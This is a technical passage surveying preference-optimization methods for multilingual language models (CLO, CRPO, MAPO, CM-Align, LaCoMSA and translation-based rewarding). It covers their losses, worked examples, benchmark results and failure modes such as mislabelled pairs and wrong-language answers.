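CLO won every comparison, but in Swahili, where it won most often, reading accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. Korean was the exception, with an 11-point gain, though part of that gain may reflect damage from supervised training that CLO avoided. Supervised training on Korean left the model's English reading accuracy at 64.9%, compared with 73% or more after training on each of the other five languages.

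CLO needs little data in the target language. With Llama-3-8B, 400 examples were enough to match supervised training on 6,400. For a low-resource language, training the whole model is safer than training only the attention layers. With Llama-2-7B in Swahili, the attention-only version lost 70% of its comparisons with the version trained on all weights.

### Ranking good and bad answers in both languages

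CLO cannot teach the model to tell a good Swahili answer from a bad one, because it never compares two Swahili answers. Cross-lingual Ranking Preference Optimization (CRPO), which *Language Chain in Alignment* introduced in August 2026, adds that comparison. It takes an English preference pair and its translation, and ranks all four answers to the translated prompt:

1. the chosen answer in the target language
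2. the chosen answer in English
3. the rejected answer in the target language
4. the rejected answer in English

A good English answer thus ranks above a bad one in the user's language, but below a good one. The loss combines supervised training on the top answer, $y_1$, with a weighted DPO comparison for each of the six pairs in the list:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRPO}} = -(1-\alpha)\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_t) - \alpha\sum_{i<j}\Delta_{ij}\,\log\sigma(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)$$

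Here $\hat r_i$ is the implicit reward of answer $i$, and $\alpha$ is 0.2, so the supervised term has four times the weight of the ranking term. The weight of a comparison is

$$\Delta_{ij} = |G_i-G_j|\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+d_{ij})}-\frac{1}{\log_2(2+d_{ij})}\right|$$

The values $G$, known as gains, are 9, 7, 5 and 4 from the top of the list down. The distance $d_{ij}$ is how many places apart the two answers are when ranked by the policy's current implicit rewards. The second factor is 0.37 for neighbours, 0.13 for answers two places apart and 0.07 for those three places apart.

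The gains are meant to stop the model from learning only to match the language. The good and bad answers in the target language differ by 4 (the quality comparison), while the good answers in the two languages differ by only 2 (the language comparison). But the distance factor partly undoes this. If the policy already ranks the answers in the intended order, the language comparison has a weight of 2 × 0.37 = 0.74 and the quality comparison has 4 × 0.13 = 0.52. If the policy has instead learned to match the language at the expense of quality, and ranks both target-language answers above both English ones, the quality comparison rises to 1.48 and the language comparison falls to 0.26.

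The target languages were Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali, and 90% of the 3,000 translated UltraFeedback items in each language went into training. The main baseline, supervised training with DPO, used the same translated pairs with their English labels, and the English originals, so it directly tests plain translation. The table gives length-corrected win rates for Llama-3-8B over a model with supervised training alone.

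| Target language | Supervised training with DPO | CLO | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.2% | 58.7% | 62.5% |
| Indonesian | 59.2% | 52.4% | 68.0% |
| Korean | 65.0% | 53.9% | 68.5% |
| Swahili | 46.2% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Bengali | 34.8% | 35.7% | 53.9% |

Plain translated pairs helped in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean, for this model and the study's two others, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In Swahili and Bengali, they made all three models worse than supervised training alone. Mistral-7B won only 24.6% of its Bengali comparisons. The paper attributes this to unstable training in languages in which the models have little ability, which fits the earlier advice to build pairs only for a language the model already writes competently.

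CRPO beat the DPO baseline in all 15 combinations of model and language, by 2 to 24 points. In three of the six low-resource cases, though, the model still did worse than with supervised training alone. After training on Chinese pairs, Mistral-7B also had a lower win rate in English with CRPO (50.6%) than with the baseline (61.3%).

GPT-5 both translated the data and judged the answers, so its own style may have influenced the results. A separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, also gave CRPO the highest average score in 11 of the 12 combinations it scored, so the gains are unlikely to reflect only one judge's preferences. However, all three base models are old, and newer multilingual models may improve less.

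### What cross-language comparisons teach

A policy can lower the loss on a cross-language pair just by changing the language it starts its answers in. Suppose it opens its replies to Swahili prompts in English 60% of the time and in Swahili 40%, and training cuts the English openings to 0.6% and changes nothing else. The log-probability of the English answer falls by 4.6, and the Swahili answer's rises by 0.9. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.55 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.45, although the Swahili answers are no better.

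CLO's results suggest that such changes explain only part of its advantage. When Lee and colleagues repeated some comparisons with an added instruction to answer in the language of the question, CLO's win rate with Llama-3-8B fell from 83.0% to 70.8% in Swahili, hardly changed in Korean, and rose from 70.4% to 86.1% in Chinese. Language choice cannot explain the rise in Chinese. CLO also did better on MMMLU, a knowledge test that accepts a correct answer in any language. In Swahili, Llama-3-8B scored 33.4% with CLO and 29.1% with supervised training on Swahili alone, though Mistral-7B showed no such gain. The supervised term may account for some of these differences, since CLO applies it only to the target language.

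The CRPO experiments give better evidence that quality labels matter. The DPO baseline, which uses these labels, beat CLO in 12 of the 15 combinations, including all nine in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean. CLO's three wins were in Swahili and Bengali. Another method, Preference Ranking Optimization, used a ranked list with a different loss. Models trained with it generally answered in the right language, but the Llama-3-8B models won only 24% of comparisons in Chinese and 12% in Swahili.

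It is less clear that CRPO's order is right. Ranking the bad target-language answer above the good English one lowered Llama-3-8B's win rate by about 2 points in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean, and made almost no difference in Bengali. In Swahili the win rate rose by 5.6 points, perhaps because the model still had more to learn about staying in Swahili.

If a model often replies in English when it should use the user's language, a few hundred CLO pairs are an easy remedy, because they need only good English answers and a translator. If the model already replies in the user's language, translated pairs in which one answer is clearly better are the better choice. CRPO can use the same data, but it needs more computation because every training example includes four answers.

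## Ranking answers by agreement with an English answer

Translating a preference pair can change which answer is better, and it trains the model on text the model did not write. MAPO avoids both problems. It ranks the model's own target-language answers by how closely they match its English answer, so no one has to label preferences. The ranking is useful only if the English answer is right and a closer match suggests a better answer, which is safer to assume for arithmetic problems than for open-ended writing such as a speech.

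### How MAPO turns samples into pairs

*MAPO* needs a question in English, its translation into the target language (Chinese, say) and a translation model. The method has four steps:

1. Sample one English solution from the model in training.
2. Sample several Chinese solutions from the same model.
3. Measure how probable the English solution is as a translation of each Chinese one.
4. Pair up the Chinese solutions, and in each pair label the one with the higher probability as chosen.

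The third step relies on *force-decoding*. A translation model normally produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a list of probabilities. In force-decoding, the developer supplies the output in advance and records the probability that the translation model assigns to each token in turn. If the English solution $e$ has $T$ tokens, the score of a Chinese solution $y$ is

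$$s(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(e_t\mid e_{<t},\,y)$$

Dividing by $T$ makes the scores easier to read but doesn't affect the ranking, because $T$ is the same for every Chinese solution to a question.

With $n$ solutions there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ten solutions give 45. The best solution is chosen in nine of them, while the fifth-best is chosen in five and rejected in four. At the start of training every pair has the same weight, so the net push on the $k$th-best solution is proportional to $n+1-2k$, which is 9 for the first, 1 for the fifth and −9 for the last. The model therefore learns mostly from the extremes, and keeping only the top and bottom solutions probably loses little.

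The direction of the translation matters. In *MAPO*, the translation model takes the Chinese solution as the source and scores the English text. The introduction to *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring that way, but the method section gives the reverse, the probability of the target-language answer given the English one. Some of the same researchers worked on MAPO, so it is easy to copy the wrong version.

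In the reverse direction, the translation model scores each Chinese solution on its own text, and every extra token lowers the total. At an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, a solution of 60 tokens totals −30 and one of 100 tokens totals −50, so short solutions win unless the developer divides by length. There is a second difference, which dividing by length does not remove. If both directions came from one consistent model, Bayes' rule would relate them:

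$$\log P(e\mid y) = \log P(y\mid e) - \log P(y) + \log P(e)$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. MAPO's direction subtracts $\log P(y)$, the credit a solution would get just for being predictable text. The reverse direction keeps that credit and also favours the kind of Chinese the translation model would produce, which is likely to be translationese.

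### The bacon problem

In one test problem in *MAPO*, 182 students suggest mashed potatoes for a school menu, 166 more than that suggest bacon, and the task is to find how many suggest bacon. The model's English solution adds the two numbers and gets 348. Before preference training, its Chinese solution wrongly treated mashed potatoes as the more popular dish, subtracted 166 from 182 and got 16. After training, the Chinese solution followed the English one step by step and reached 348.

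The paper gives the wrong solution a score of 2.65 and the right one 0.97, where lower means a closer match. It calls these scores perplexities, but they are most likely average negative log-probabilities per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average and cannot be below 1, because no probability exceeds 1, so 0.97 cannot be a perplexity.

| | Wrong solution (16) | Right solution (348) |
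|---|---|---|
| Score in the paper | 2.65 | 0.97 |
| Typical probability per English token, on this reading | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Perplexity, on this reading | 14.2 | 2.6 |

The answers rank in the same order on both scales. The choice of scale matters to a developer who wants to drop pairs with nearly equal scores, because a gap of 0.5 means something quite different on each.

The example makes the score look better at detecting wrong arithmetic than it is. The correct solution is almost a sentence-by-sentence translation of the English one. The wrong solution is worded differently throughout, so it would have scored badly even if its answer had been 348.

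### What happened in the experiments

The main results come from models that are now old. The weakest, MathOctopus 7B, is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on school mathematics in several languages. The researchers translated 1,700 arithmetic problems from NumGLUE, an English collection, into nine languages and scored the model's solutions with NLLB-600M, a small translation model. They ran three rounds of DPO, each of at most 1,000 steps, and sampled new solutions from the trained model between rounds. Training took about four hours on eight H100 GPUs.

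The table shows average accuracy over ten languages, including English. MSVAMP consists of word problems unrelated to the training data. The MGSM problems match the data from the model's earlier supervised training, and the NumGLUE test problems match the ones in the preference pairs.

| MathOctopus 7B | MSVAMP | MGSM | NumGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41.2% | 39.5% | 37.1% |
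| After round 1 | 54.9% | 38.4% | 42.3% |
| After round 2 | 56.1% | 40.3% | 44.2% |
| After round 3 | 57.4% | 41.6% | 50.4% |

Most of the gain on MSVAMP came in the first round. Languages that started low improved most, with Bengali going from 27.7% to 48.8%. English rose too, from 46.4% to 58.4%, although the preference pairs contained no English.

The 2.1-point gain on MGSM is too small to mean much on 2,500 test items. The model may have limited the gain more than the method did, since MistralMathOctopus 7B, which started from a stronger base, rose from 58.0% to 67.3% on MGSM and from 59.0% to 74.6% on MSVAMP. But some of the improvement on MSVAMP may come from training on similar problems. When the researchers fine-tuned MathOctopus 7B on its own correct solutions without ranking them, its MSVAMP score rose by 7.5 points and its MGSM score fell by 5.1.

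*MAPO* attributes the gains to closer agreement between the model's reasoning in English and in other languages. Its evidence is that, of the problems the model solved in another language, the share it also solved in English rose for every language. But that share would have risen anyway, because the model's English accuracy went up by 12 points. If success in the two languages were unrelated, the share would equal the English accuracy.

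Accuracy rose quickly in the first 100 steps of training and then stayed roughly level, while agreement with English kept increasing. This suggests that the model continued learning to imitate its English solutions without solving more problems. It therefore makes sense to choose the final checkpoint by accuracy on held-out problems. The researchers instead chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which measures only how well the policy reproduces the ranking.

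The choice of translation model made little difference. MetaMathOctopus 7B scored 53.0% on MSVAMP before training. After one round, it scored 61.1% with NLLB-600M, 59.9% with a version of mBART and 61.4% with M2M-1.2B. Larger NLLB models produced similar results. These translation models were built to handle all the languages tested, so the finding may not hold for a language they barely cover.

The choice of questions mattered far more. When the researchers built pairs from the questions in the model's supervised training data, accuracy on MSVAMP fell to 31.6%, well below its starting point. The model had largely memorised those solutions, so its samples were nearly identical. Self-BLEU, which measures how much the wording of samples for one question overlaps, was 0.84 for these questions outside English and 0.60 for the NumGLUE ones. When samples are near-copies, they are ranked by trivial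 differences in wording, and DPO then trains the model on those differences. Before scoring anything, it is worth sampling answers to about a hundred questions and checking how often answers to the same question reach different results.

### Where the ranking goes wrong

The most obvious danger is that the English solution is wrong. MathOctopus 7B solved only 46.9% of the English test problems from NumGLUE, so if it did about as well on the training problems, more than half of the English solutions in the first round were wrong. The preference pairs still helped. A wrong English solution does not always cause a wrong Chinese solution to be preferred over a correct one, because a model that fails a problem in English often fails it in Chinese too, and then both solutions in the pair are wrong. The harm is greatest when the model sometimes solves the problem in Chinese, because solutions that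 share the English mistake then rank above the correct ones.

A correct reference can also mislead, if the target-language solution is right but takes another route. Suppose a jacket costs 40 euros and is reduced by 25%. Here are an English solution and two Spanish ones:

| | Solution | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| English reference | 25% of 40 is 10. 40 − 10 = 30. The jacket costs 30 euros. | Right |
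| Spanish A | Se paga el 75% del precio: 0,75 × 40 = 30 euros. | Right |
| Spanish B | El 25% de 40 es 10. 40 + 10 = 50. La chaqueta cuesta 50 euros. | Wrong |

Spanish B is a translation of the English solution except for a plus sign and the final number, which appears twice. If the English solution has 25 tokens, the translation model might assign a probability of 0.01 to the three tokens that don't match Spanish B and 0.6 to the other 22, for a score of −1.00. Given Spanish A, it might assign 0.6 to only 12 tokens and 0.1 to the other 13, for a score of −1.44. MAPO would then choose Spanish B, the incorrect solution, because it averages over all the tokens when only a few of them decide whether the answer is correct.

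This ranking can indirectly favor longer answers. The translation model scores the same English text each time, so a long Chinese solution isn't penalized for its extra tokens. It may even score higher, because the English steps are easier to predict when the Chinese spells out more of them. A terse solution that skips a step therefore tends to lose to a wordier one that is no more correct. Comparing the average length of chosen and rejected answers will show whether this has happened.

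Long answers are also hard to score, because Meta trained the NLLB models mainly on single sentences, with inputs of no more than 512 tokens. A solution to a school problem fits easily within that limit, but a two-page explanation of how vaccines work does not. A developer learns little from the score of such a long text, or of a truncated version.

Agreement with an English answer is not a useful measure of quality for open-ended requests, since two good poems about autumn may have nothing in common beyond the season. It can also be the wrong goal for practical questions. If a user asks in Japanese how much money to give at a wedding, the model should not prefer the answer closest to the advice it would give an American guest. MAPO is a reasonable method for problems with one right answer and a short solution, which are the only kind it was tested on.

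### Choosing a better English reference

*CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses some of these problems. It keeps the English reference but changes how to choose it and how to compare other answers with it.

The model writes 30 answers to the English prompt and 30 to each translation of it. CM-Align picks the English answer that agrees best with the other 29 as the reference, assuming the model's mistakes vary more than its correct answers do. If 19 of 30 solutions to the bacon problem end in 348, seven in 16 and four in other numbers, the reference is one of the 19. CM-Align then compares each Spanish answer with the reference, labels the most consistent one as chosen and the least consistent one as rejected, and leaves the other 28 unused.

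The definition of consistency depends on the task. The last column of the table gives the weight of the extra likelihood term, which the researchers tuned separately for each task.

| Task | How CM-Align compares two answers | Weight of the likelihood term |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether the final numbers are equal | 1.0 |
| Code | 0.7 × CodeBLEU + 0.3 × CodeBERTScore | 0.1 |
| General instructions | Cosine similarity of text embeddings | 0 |

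CodeBLEU measures how much two programs overlap in tokens and structure, and CodeBERTScore compares them using a neural network trained on code. Before using either, CM-Align removes comments, renames variables and standardises the layout, so that a French comment or a variable called `total` instead of `sum` doesn't affect the score. For general instructions, an embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and answers with similar content should have vectors that point in similar directions.

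The mathematics measure solves the problem in the jacket example because it ignores wording. Spanish A ends in 30 and matches the English answer, while Spanish B ends in 50 and doesn't. The code measure only partly solves the problem. A function that adds up a list with a loop is as correct as one that calls a built-in sum, but the two look quite different, so the method can still reject a good program because it is written differently. If the prompts come with tests, running the programs against them is better.

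For general instructions, the most consistent English answer is the most typical one but may not be the best, because unusually perceptive answers are outliers just as confused ones are. For these instructions, the pairs probably train the model to avoid answers that go off topic or stop halfway.

### How well CM-Align works

The researchers used 4,500 mathematics questions, 2,000 coding tasks and 1,500 general instructions, and translated each into Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian with GPT-4o. The mathematics questions alone required sampling 675,000 answers from each model.

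The table gives averages before and after training, over ten languages for mathematics (MGSM) and seven for the other two tasks. Some of these languages, such as Bengali and German, were not in the training pairs. The last column is a length-corrected win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 58.8% → 65.1% | 29.4% → 47.4% | 33.6% → 42.8% |
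| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 57.0% → 60.7% | 46.5% → 59.0% | 26.2% → 40.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 57.9% → 61.2% | 38.9% → 53.3% | 44.1% → 55.3% |

To find out how much the choice of reference contributes, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics pairs built with three different references.

| English reference | Share of references that are correct | MGSM, five trained languages | MGSM, five other languages |
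|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at random | 81.0% | 67.3% | 56.8% |
| An answer with the most common result | 90.8% | 70.2% | 60.0% |
| An answer known to be correct | 100% | 72.3% | 59.4% |

Voting removed about half of the wrong references, and the average over all ten languages rose from 62.0% to 65.1%. Knowing the correct answers would have added only another 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. A random reference, which is close to what MAPO uses, still improved on the untrained model's 58.8%. A voted reference beat a random one by about 4 points on both code and general instructions. But most of the difference on code was in Bengali and German, the two languages without training pairs.

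The second ablation used embedding similarity for every task. Accuracy fell to 57.8% in mathematics, slightly worse than with no training, and from 47.4% to 35.1% in code. Two solutions to the bacon problem that differ only in their final number have almost the same embedding, so the ranking depends on things other than that number. For any task with a checkable result, the comparison should use that result.

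In a further test, much stronger models wrote the answers. Llama-3.2-3B scored 68.3% after training on answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 65.1% after training on its own. Answers from the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math brought no further improvement (67.8%). These results are evidence against a strict rule that pairs must be on-policy. The likelihood term may partly explain them, because at full weight it trains the small model to reproduce the stronger model's solutions as well as to prefer them.

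CM-Align drops any mathematics question on which all the answers agree, since there is nothing to rank. The 2025 experiments used small models that often failed at school mathematics. A current model will solve most such problems every time in the major languages, so almost all the questions would be dropped. The questions need to be hard enough that the model's answers differ.

### What the pair accuracy means

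For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as accurate if the chosen answer was correct and the rejected one was not. Of CM-Align's pairs, 91.7% were accurate with Llama-3.2-3B, 89.2% with Qwen2.5-3B and 78.9% with Llama-3-8B. Between 7% and 17% of MAPO's pairs were accurate.

The second range is low largely because this measure counts a pair of two correct answers, or two wrong ones, as a miss. Random selection scored 13.9% with Llama-3.2-3B. It is just as likely to put the wrong answer first as the right one, so about 14% of its pairs must have been reversed, and the remaining 72% were ties. MAPO's low scores therefore mean that most of its pairs don't separate a correct answer from a wrong one. Training on such pairs is wasteful, but far less harmful than if 83% or more of them were mislabelled.

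CM-Align's misses differ in that they all come from wrong English references. The chosen answer always has the same final number as the reference and the rejected answer never does, so a pair is accurate exactly when the reference is right. About 21% of the pairs for Llama-3-8B therefore rested on a wrong English answer. Some of those pairs ranked a wrong answer above a correct one, and others compared two wrong answers. Even so, training with the correct answers as references improved that model's average by only 0.4 points.

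The program that extracts the final number also introduces errors. It removes commas between digits and takes the last number in the text, which works for English numbers like 1,250. But French and Russian use a comma where English uses a decimal point, so the program reads *2,5* as 25. A French solution that ends in *2,5* therefore won't match an English one that ends in 2.5, but a French solution that ends in *2.5* will. Pairing the two French solutions would teach the model to write French numbers the English way. The program also reads *1.250*, a common Spanish way to write 1,250, as 1.25. Most school problems have small whole-number answers, so these errors probably affected few pairs. Anyone reusing the code should still read numbers according to each language's conventions, or have the model put its result in a fixed format at the end.

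### Comparing with several English answers

Choosing a single reference discards the other 29 English answers. Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen (2026), in *LaCoMSA*, use them all. They take the vectors that the model itself computes in its middle layers, where texts with the same meaning tend to be close together whatever their language, and score each target-language answer by its average similarity to the English ones:

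$$r(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(h_y,\,h_i)$$

Here $h_y$ is the vector of the target-language answer and $h_1$ to $h_N$ are the vectors of the English answers. When every vector has length 1, this is the same as comparing $h_y$ with the average English vector, so one odd English answer among ten has little influence. The method needs neither a translation model nor a separate embedding model.

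Ranking by this score alone made the model worse in every language tested except English. Tran and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model on 3,000 prompts in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French, with ten sampled answers per prompt. Its average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.3% to 12.5% after one round, then fell to 6.4% after the second. By then it had risen to 26.0% in English but fallen to between 1.1% and 1.9% in the other four languages. The text most similar to an English answer is another English answer, so when the model replied to a Spanish prompt in English, that reply was likely to rank first. Each round made such replies more common.

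Their remedy is a weight that depends on the language of the answer. They compare the answer's vector in the final layer, where languages separate, with an average vector for the target language and one for English. Call the difference between the two similarities $\varphi$, which is positive if the answer is closer to the target language. With the paper's settings, the new score is

$$r'(y) = \sigma\big(0.5\,[\varphi(y) - r(y)]\big)\cdot r(y)$$

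Suppose an English reply to a Spanish prompt has $r = 0.9$ and $\varphi = -0.3$, and a Spanish reply has $r = 0.8$ and $\varphi = 0.3$. Their weights are 0.35 and 0.44, and their new scores are 0.32 and 0.35, so the Spanish reply now ranks higher. With this correction, the average win rate rose to 18.8% after the first round and 19.1% after the second.

MAPO and CM-Align can fail in the same way. An English reply to a Chinese question is easy to "translate" into English because the translation model can more or less copy it, and the number 348 is the same in any language. The language weight doesn't always prevent this failure. In the example above, the English reply would have ranked above the Spanish one if the Spanish reply's $r$ had been 0.7 instead of 0.8. It is safer to remove every off-language answer with a language detector before ranking the rest.

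### Voting across languages, and errors that every answer shares

Voting works when the model's wrong answers differ from each other, but sometimes the model repeats the same one. In the CM-Align experiment, a random English answer was right 81% of the time. If each answer independently had an 81% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote over 30 answers would be right on more than 99.9% of questions. The vote was actually right on 90.8%. On most of the remaining questions, the model must have repeatedly given the same wrong answer, so sampling more answers would not have helped.

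One possible remedy is to pool the final numbers from all languages and use the most common one as the reference, which requires no new samples. Whether this helps depends on where the errors are. Suppose the model answers the bacon problem 30 times each in English, Spanish, French and Russian, and every wrong answer is 16. The table shows what happens to the Spanish pair.

| Correct answers in English | Correct answers in each other language | Pair with an English vote | Pair with a pooled vote |
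|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 | Correct | Reversed |
| 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 | Reversed | Correct |
| 0 of 30 | 6 of 30 | Reversed | Reversed |
| 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | None | None |

In the first row, votes from three weaker languages override a correct English majority. In the second, they correct an English mistake, perhaps one caused by an ambiguity that the translations resolve. Llama-3.2-3B scored 71.6% in English on MGSM and between 59.6% and 67.2% in the four other training languages, close enough that pooling might help. Qwen2.5-3B scored 81.6% in English but 3.2% in Swahili, so its Swahili votes would be little more than noise. Before any training, a developer can check whether pooling helps by counting how often each kind of vote is right on a few hundred questions with known answers.

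The third row is the worst case. The model gives the wrong answer in every language, with a few exceptions, and both kinds of vote train it to drop those exceptions. The scores don't show that this is happening. Keeping only questions with a large majority would make the problem worse, because these questions have the largest majorities, though that filter is sensible when mistakes are scattered. The last row does no damage because it produces no pair, but it also leaves the model's error uncorrected.

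Finding such errors takes evidence from outside the model. Where an answer key exists, or tests for a coding task, it should replace the vote. Without either, a developer can solve the questions with an unrelated model and drop those where its answer differs from the majority. This misses mistakes that both models make, so it is worth having a person work through a few dozen of the questions on which every answer agrees.

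## Pairing translated English answers with the model's own target-language answers

MAPO and CM-Align use the model's English answer only as a reference for judging other answers. In Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding, which Yang and colleagues proposed in October 2024, the model translates its English answer into the target language, and the translation becomes the chosen answer. The rejected answer is the model's direct answer to the target-language prompt. The method needs no reward model, judge or answer key. It assumes that if a model answers better in English, its English answer will still be better after translation.

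### Building pairs in both directions

Call the English prompt $x_e$ and its translation $x_t$, and the model's direct answers $y_e$ and $y_t$. The model translates each answer into the other language, which gives $y_{e\to t}$ and $y_{t\to e}$. Two rules then fix the labels, with the chosen answer on the left:

$$\text{for } x_t:\;\; y_{e\to t} \succ y_t \qquad\qquad \text{for } x_e:\;\; y_e \succ y_{t\to e}$$

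Suppose the prompt asks how to keep sliced apples from going brown. The model gives good advice in English and bad advice in German.

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| German | Wende die Scheiben in Zitronensaft und stelle sie in den Kühlschrank. (translation from English) | Lass die Scheiben offen auf einem Teller liegen. (direct answer) |
| English | Toss the slices in lemon juice and put them in the fridge. (direct answer) | Leave the slices uncovered on a plate. (translation from German) |

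Both labels are right because each translation keeps the content of the original. But if the prompt asks for a rhyming bakery slogan and the model writes a good one in each language, translation will probably lose both rhymes. The German pair will then have a chosen slogan that doesn't rhyme and a rejected one that does, while the English pair will be in the right order. Translation damages the chosen answer in German and the rejected answer in English, so the English labels should be more reliable when the model is about equally good in both languages.

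With four target languages, the model answers each prompt directly in English and in each target language. It then translates the English answer into all four target languages and a randomly chosen target-language answer into English. These ten texts make five pairs, one per language. By comparison, CM-Align samples 150 answers for a prompt in five languages.

The paper's translation prompt includes the answer but not the question. If an answer about a leaking dishwasher begins "Clean the seal with warm water", the model could translate "seal" as the German word for the animal. Adding the question to the prompt would reduce such errors with little extra compute.

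Training uses the DPO loss plus the likelihood term, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$. The reference model is the model from the start of the round.

After one pass over the pairs, the trained model answers all the prompts again, translates its new English answers, and becomes the reference model for the next round. If its English answers have improved, the chosen answers in every other language should improve too.

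The rejected German answer is on-policy. The chosen answer is harder to classify because the model generated it when asked to translate, and might rarely generate the same text from the German prompt.

### How often the labels are right

Yang and colleagues tested the assumption on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with prompts from Alpagasus, a filtered collection of English instructions. GPT-4 scored the direct and translated answers to 100 prompts on a scale of 0 to 10. It also compared the two answers in 100 pairs per language. In the English row, the translations come from the other languages.

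| Language | Direct answers | Translated answers | Labels GPT-4 confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.60 | 8.03 | 72% |
| Spanish | 8.34 | 9.32 | 57% |
| Italian | 6.66 | 8.72 | 57% |
| French | 6.43 | 9.17 | 60% |
| German | 4.69 | 8.96 | 70% |
| Russian | 2.21 | 7.75 | 74% |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 7.89 | 79% |

Translations had the higher average score in every non-English language, but the assumption that they are better holds much less well for individual pairs. Translated Italian answers scored 2.1 points higher on average than direct ones, yet GPT-4 confirmed only 57% of the Italian labels. A minority of very bad direct answers can produce a large average gap even when most pairs are close. Some of the other 43% may be ties rather than reversed pairs, but the model can't learn about quality from a tie either.

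### What two rounds of training achieved

For the main experiment, the researchers used Google Translate to put 1,000 Alpagasus prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on X-AlpacaEval, which has 805 open-ended prompts in each language. The supervised model was trained to reproduce the translated English answers, without rejected answers. The length-corrected figures come from the follow-up study by Yang and colleagues (2025).

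| Language | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Supervised | Untrained, length-corrected | Round 2, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24.9% | 30.1% | 34.1% | 21.9% | 23.5% | 27.1% |
| Spanish | 18.1% | 21.8% | 21.2% | 19.0% | 17.5% | 15.9% |
| Russian | 7.8% | 18.0% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 6.4% | 13.5% |
| German | 8.7% | 16.9% | 16.0% | 16.7% | 7.7% | 12.2% |
| French | 14.2% | 17.5% | 20.3% | 18.2% | 13.6% | 15.2% |
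| Average | 14.72% | 20.86% | 22.18% | 18.32% | 13.74% | 16.79% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The second round raised the average slightly, but the length-corrected average fell from its first-round level of 17.6%. In Spanish, the final model scored below the untrained model.

Supervised training on the translated answers, without DPO, produced about three-quarters of the improvement outside English. Averaged over the four target languages, the win rate rose from 12.2% to 17.4% with supervised training and to 19.2% with two rounds of DPO. In German, supervised training worked slightly better than two rounds of DPO.

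DPO had its clearest advantage in English, where supervised training made the model worse. The chosen English answers are the model's own, so they contain nothing new to copy, and the improvement must come largely from moving away from the rejected answers. Length accounts for part of the gain, which shrinks from 9.2 points to 3.6 after correcting for it.

Multiple-choice scores barely changed. Average accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose from 56.7% to 56.9%, so training seems to have changed how the model answers rather than its knowledge.

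The method also worked on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which rose from 16.0% to 21.9% on average, compared with 17.7% with supervised training. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a much weaker model, rose from 3.4% to 7.2% with GPT-4o as the judge.

Other groups have had less success with this method. Zhang and colleagues used it as a baseline for CM-Align and tested three models on OMGEval, a set of open-ended prompts localised and checked by people. English win rates rose by 8 to 20 points. But in Spanish, the win rate fell from 27.7% to 7.0% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 17.8% to 4.0% for Qwen2.5-3B. The larger Llama-3-8B changed little in most languages, though it lost 22 points in Bengali, which had no training pairs.

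The drops in Spanish are steep enough to suggest broken or wrong-language answers rather than awkward style. One possible cause is that a small model asked to translate an English answer into Spanish sometimes returns English text, which then becomes the chosen answer to a Spanish prompt. A language detector can catch such translations before training.

*Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) also used the method as a baseline on three small models, with training data annotated by native speakers. Llama-3.2-1B's overall score rose by 0.3 points, while Qwen2.5-1.5B's fell by 1.1 and Gemma-3-4B's by 0.5.

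### Answering in the right language and answering better

The Japanese scores show that a high pair accuracy can partly reflect which language the answers are in, rather than how good they are otherwise. The model's direct Japanese answers averaged 0.76 out of 10, although it could write Japanese, since its translations averaged 7.89. The direct answers were often in the wrong language, and GPT-4's instructions made the language of the answer the first criterion.

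If 60% of the direct Japanese answers were off-language and always lost, an overall accuracy of 79% would mean that GPT-4 confirmed only 19 of the remaining 40 pairs in every hundred, which is no better than chance. This would explain why Japanese pair accuracy fell sharply once training made off-language answers rarer.

The gains in Chinese are ambiguous for the same reason. The training data had no Chinese preference pairs, yet after one round the trained model's win rate against the untrained one exceeded its loss rate by 32 points. Some of that lead may come from better answers, and some may come from the trained model answering in Chinese more often.

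Language choice cannot explain all of the gains, though. There were also gains in English, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct improved by 4.7 points in the four target languages even though it seldom answered in the wrong language to begin with.

A separate mathematics experiment also points to better answers. The prompts told Llama-3-8B-Instruct which language to use, and the researchers kept only training questions that it had solved correctly in English. On Spanish MGSM problems, only 1.2% of the untrained model's answers were off-language, yet accuracy rose from 45.6% to 64.0% over two rounds. (Their rerun of MAPO reached up to 62.8%.)

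But part of that 18-point gain may reflect a low starting score specific to that study's prompts or settings. In the CM-Align study, the same model already scored 63.6% on the Spanish problems before training, and 65.6% after training with this method.

*Language Chain in Alignment* compares language and quality separately, whereas this method uses one label for both. A developer can still separate the two before training by running a language detector over the rejected answers and measuring pair accuracy only where both answers are in the target language. If that accuracy is close to 50%, the pairs mainly teach language choice, which a few hundred CLO pairs would also teach.

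### Translationese as a learned preference

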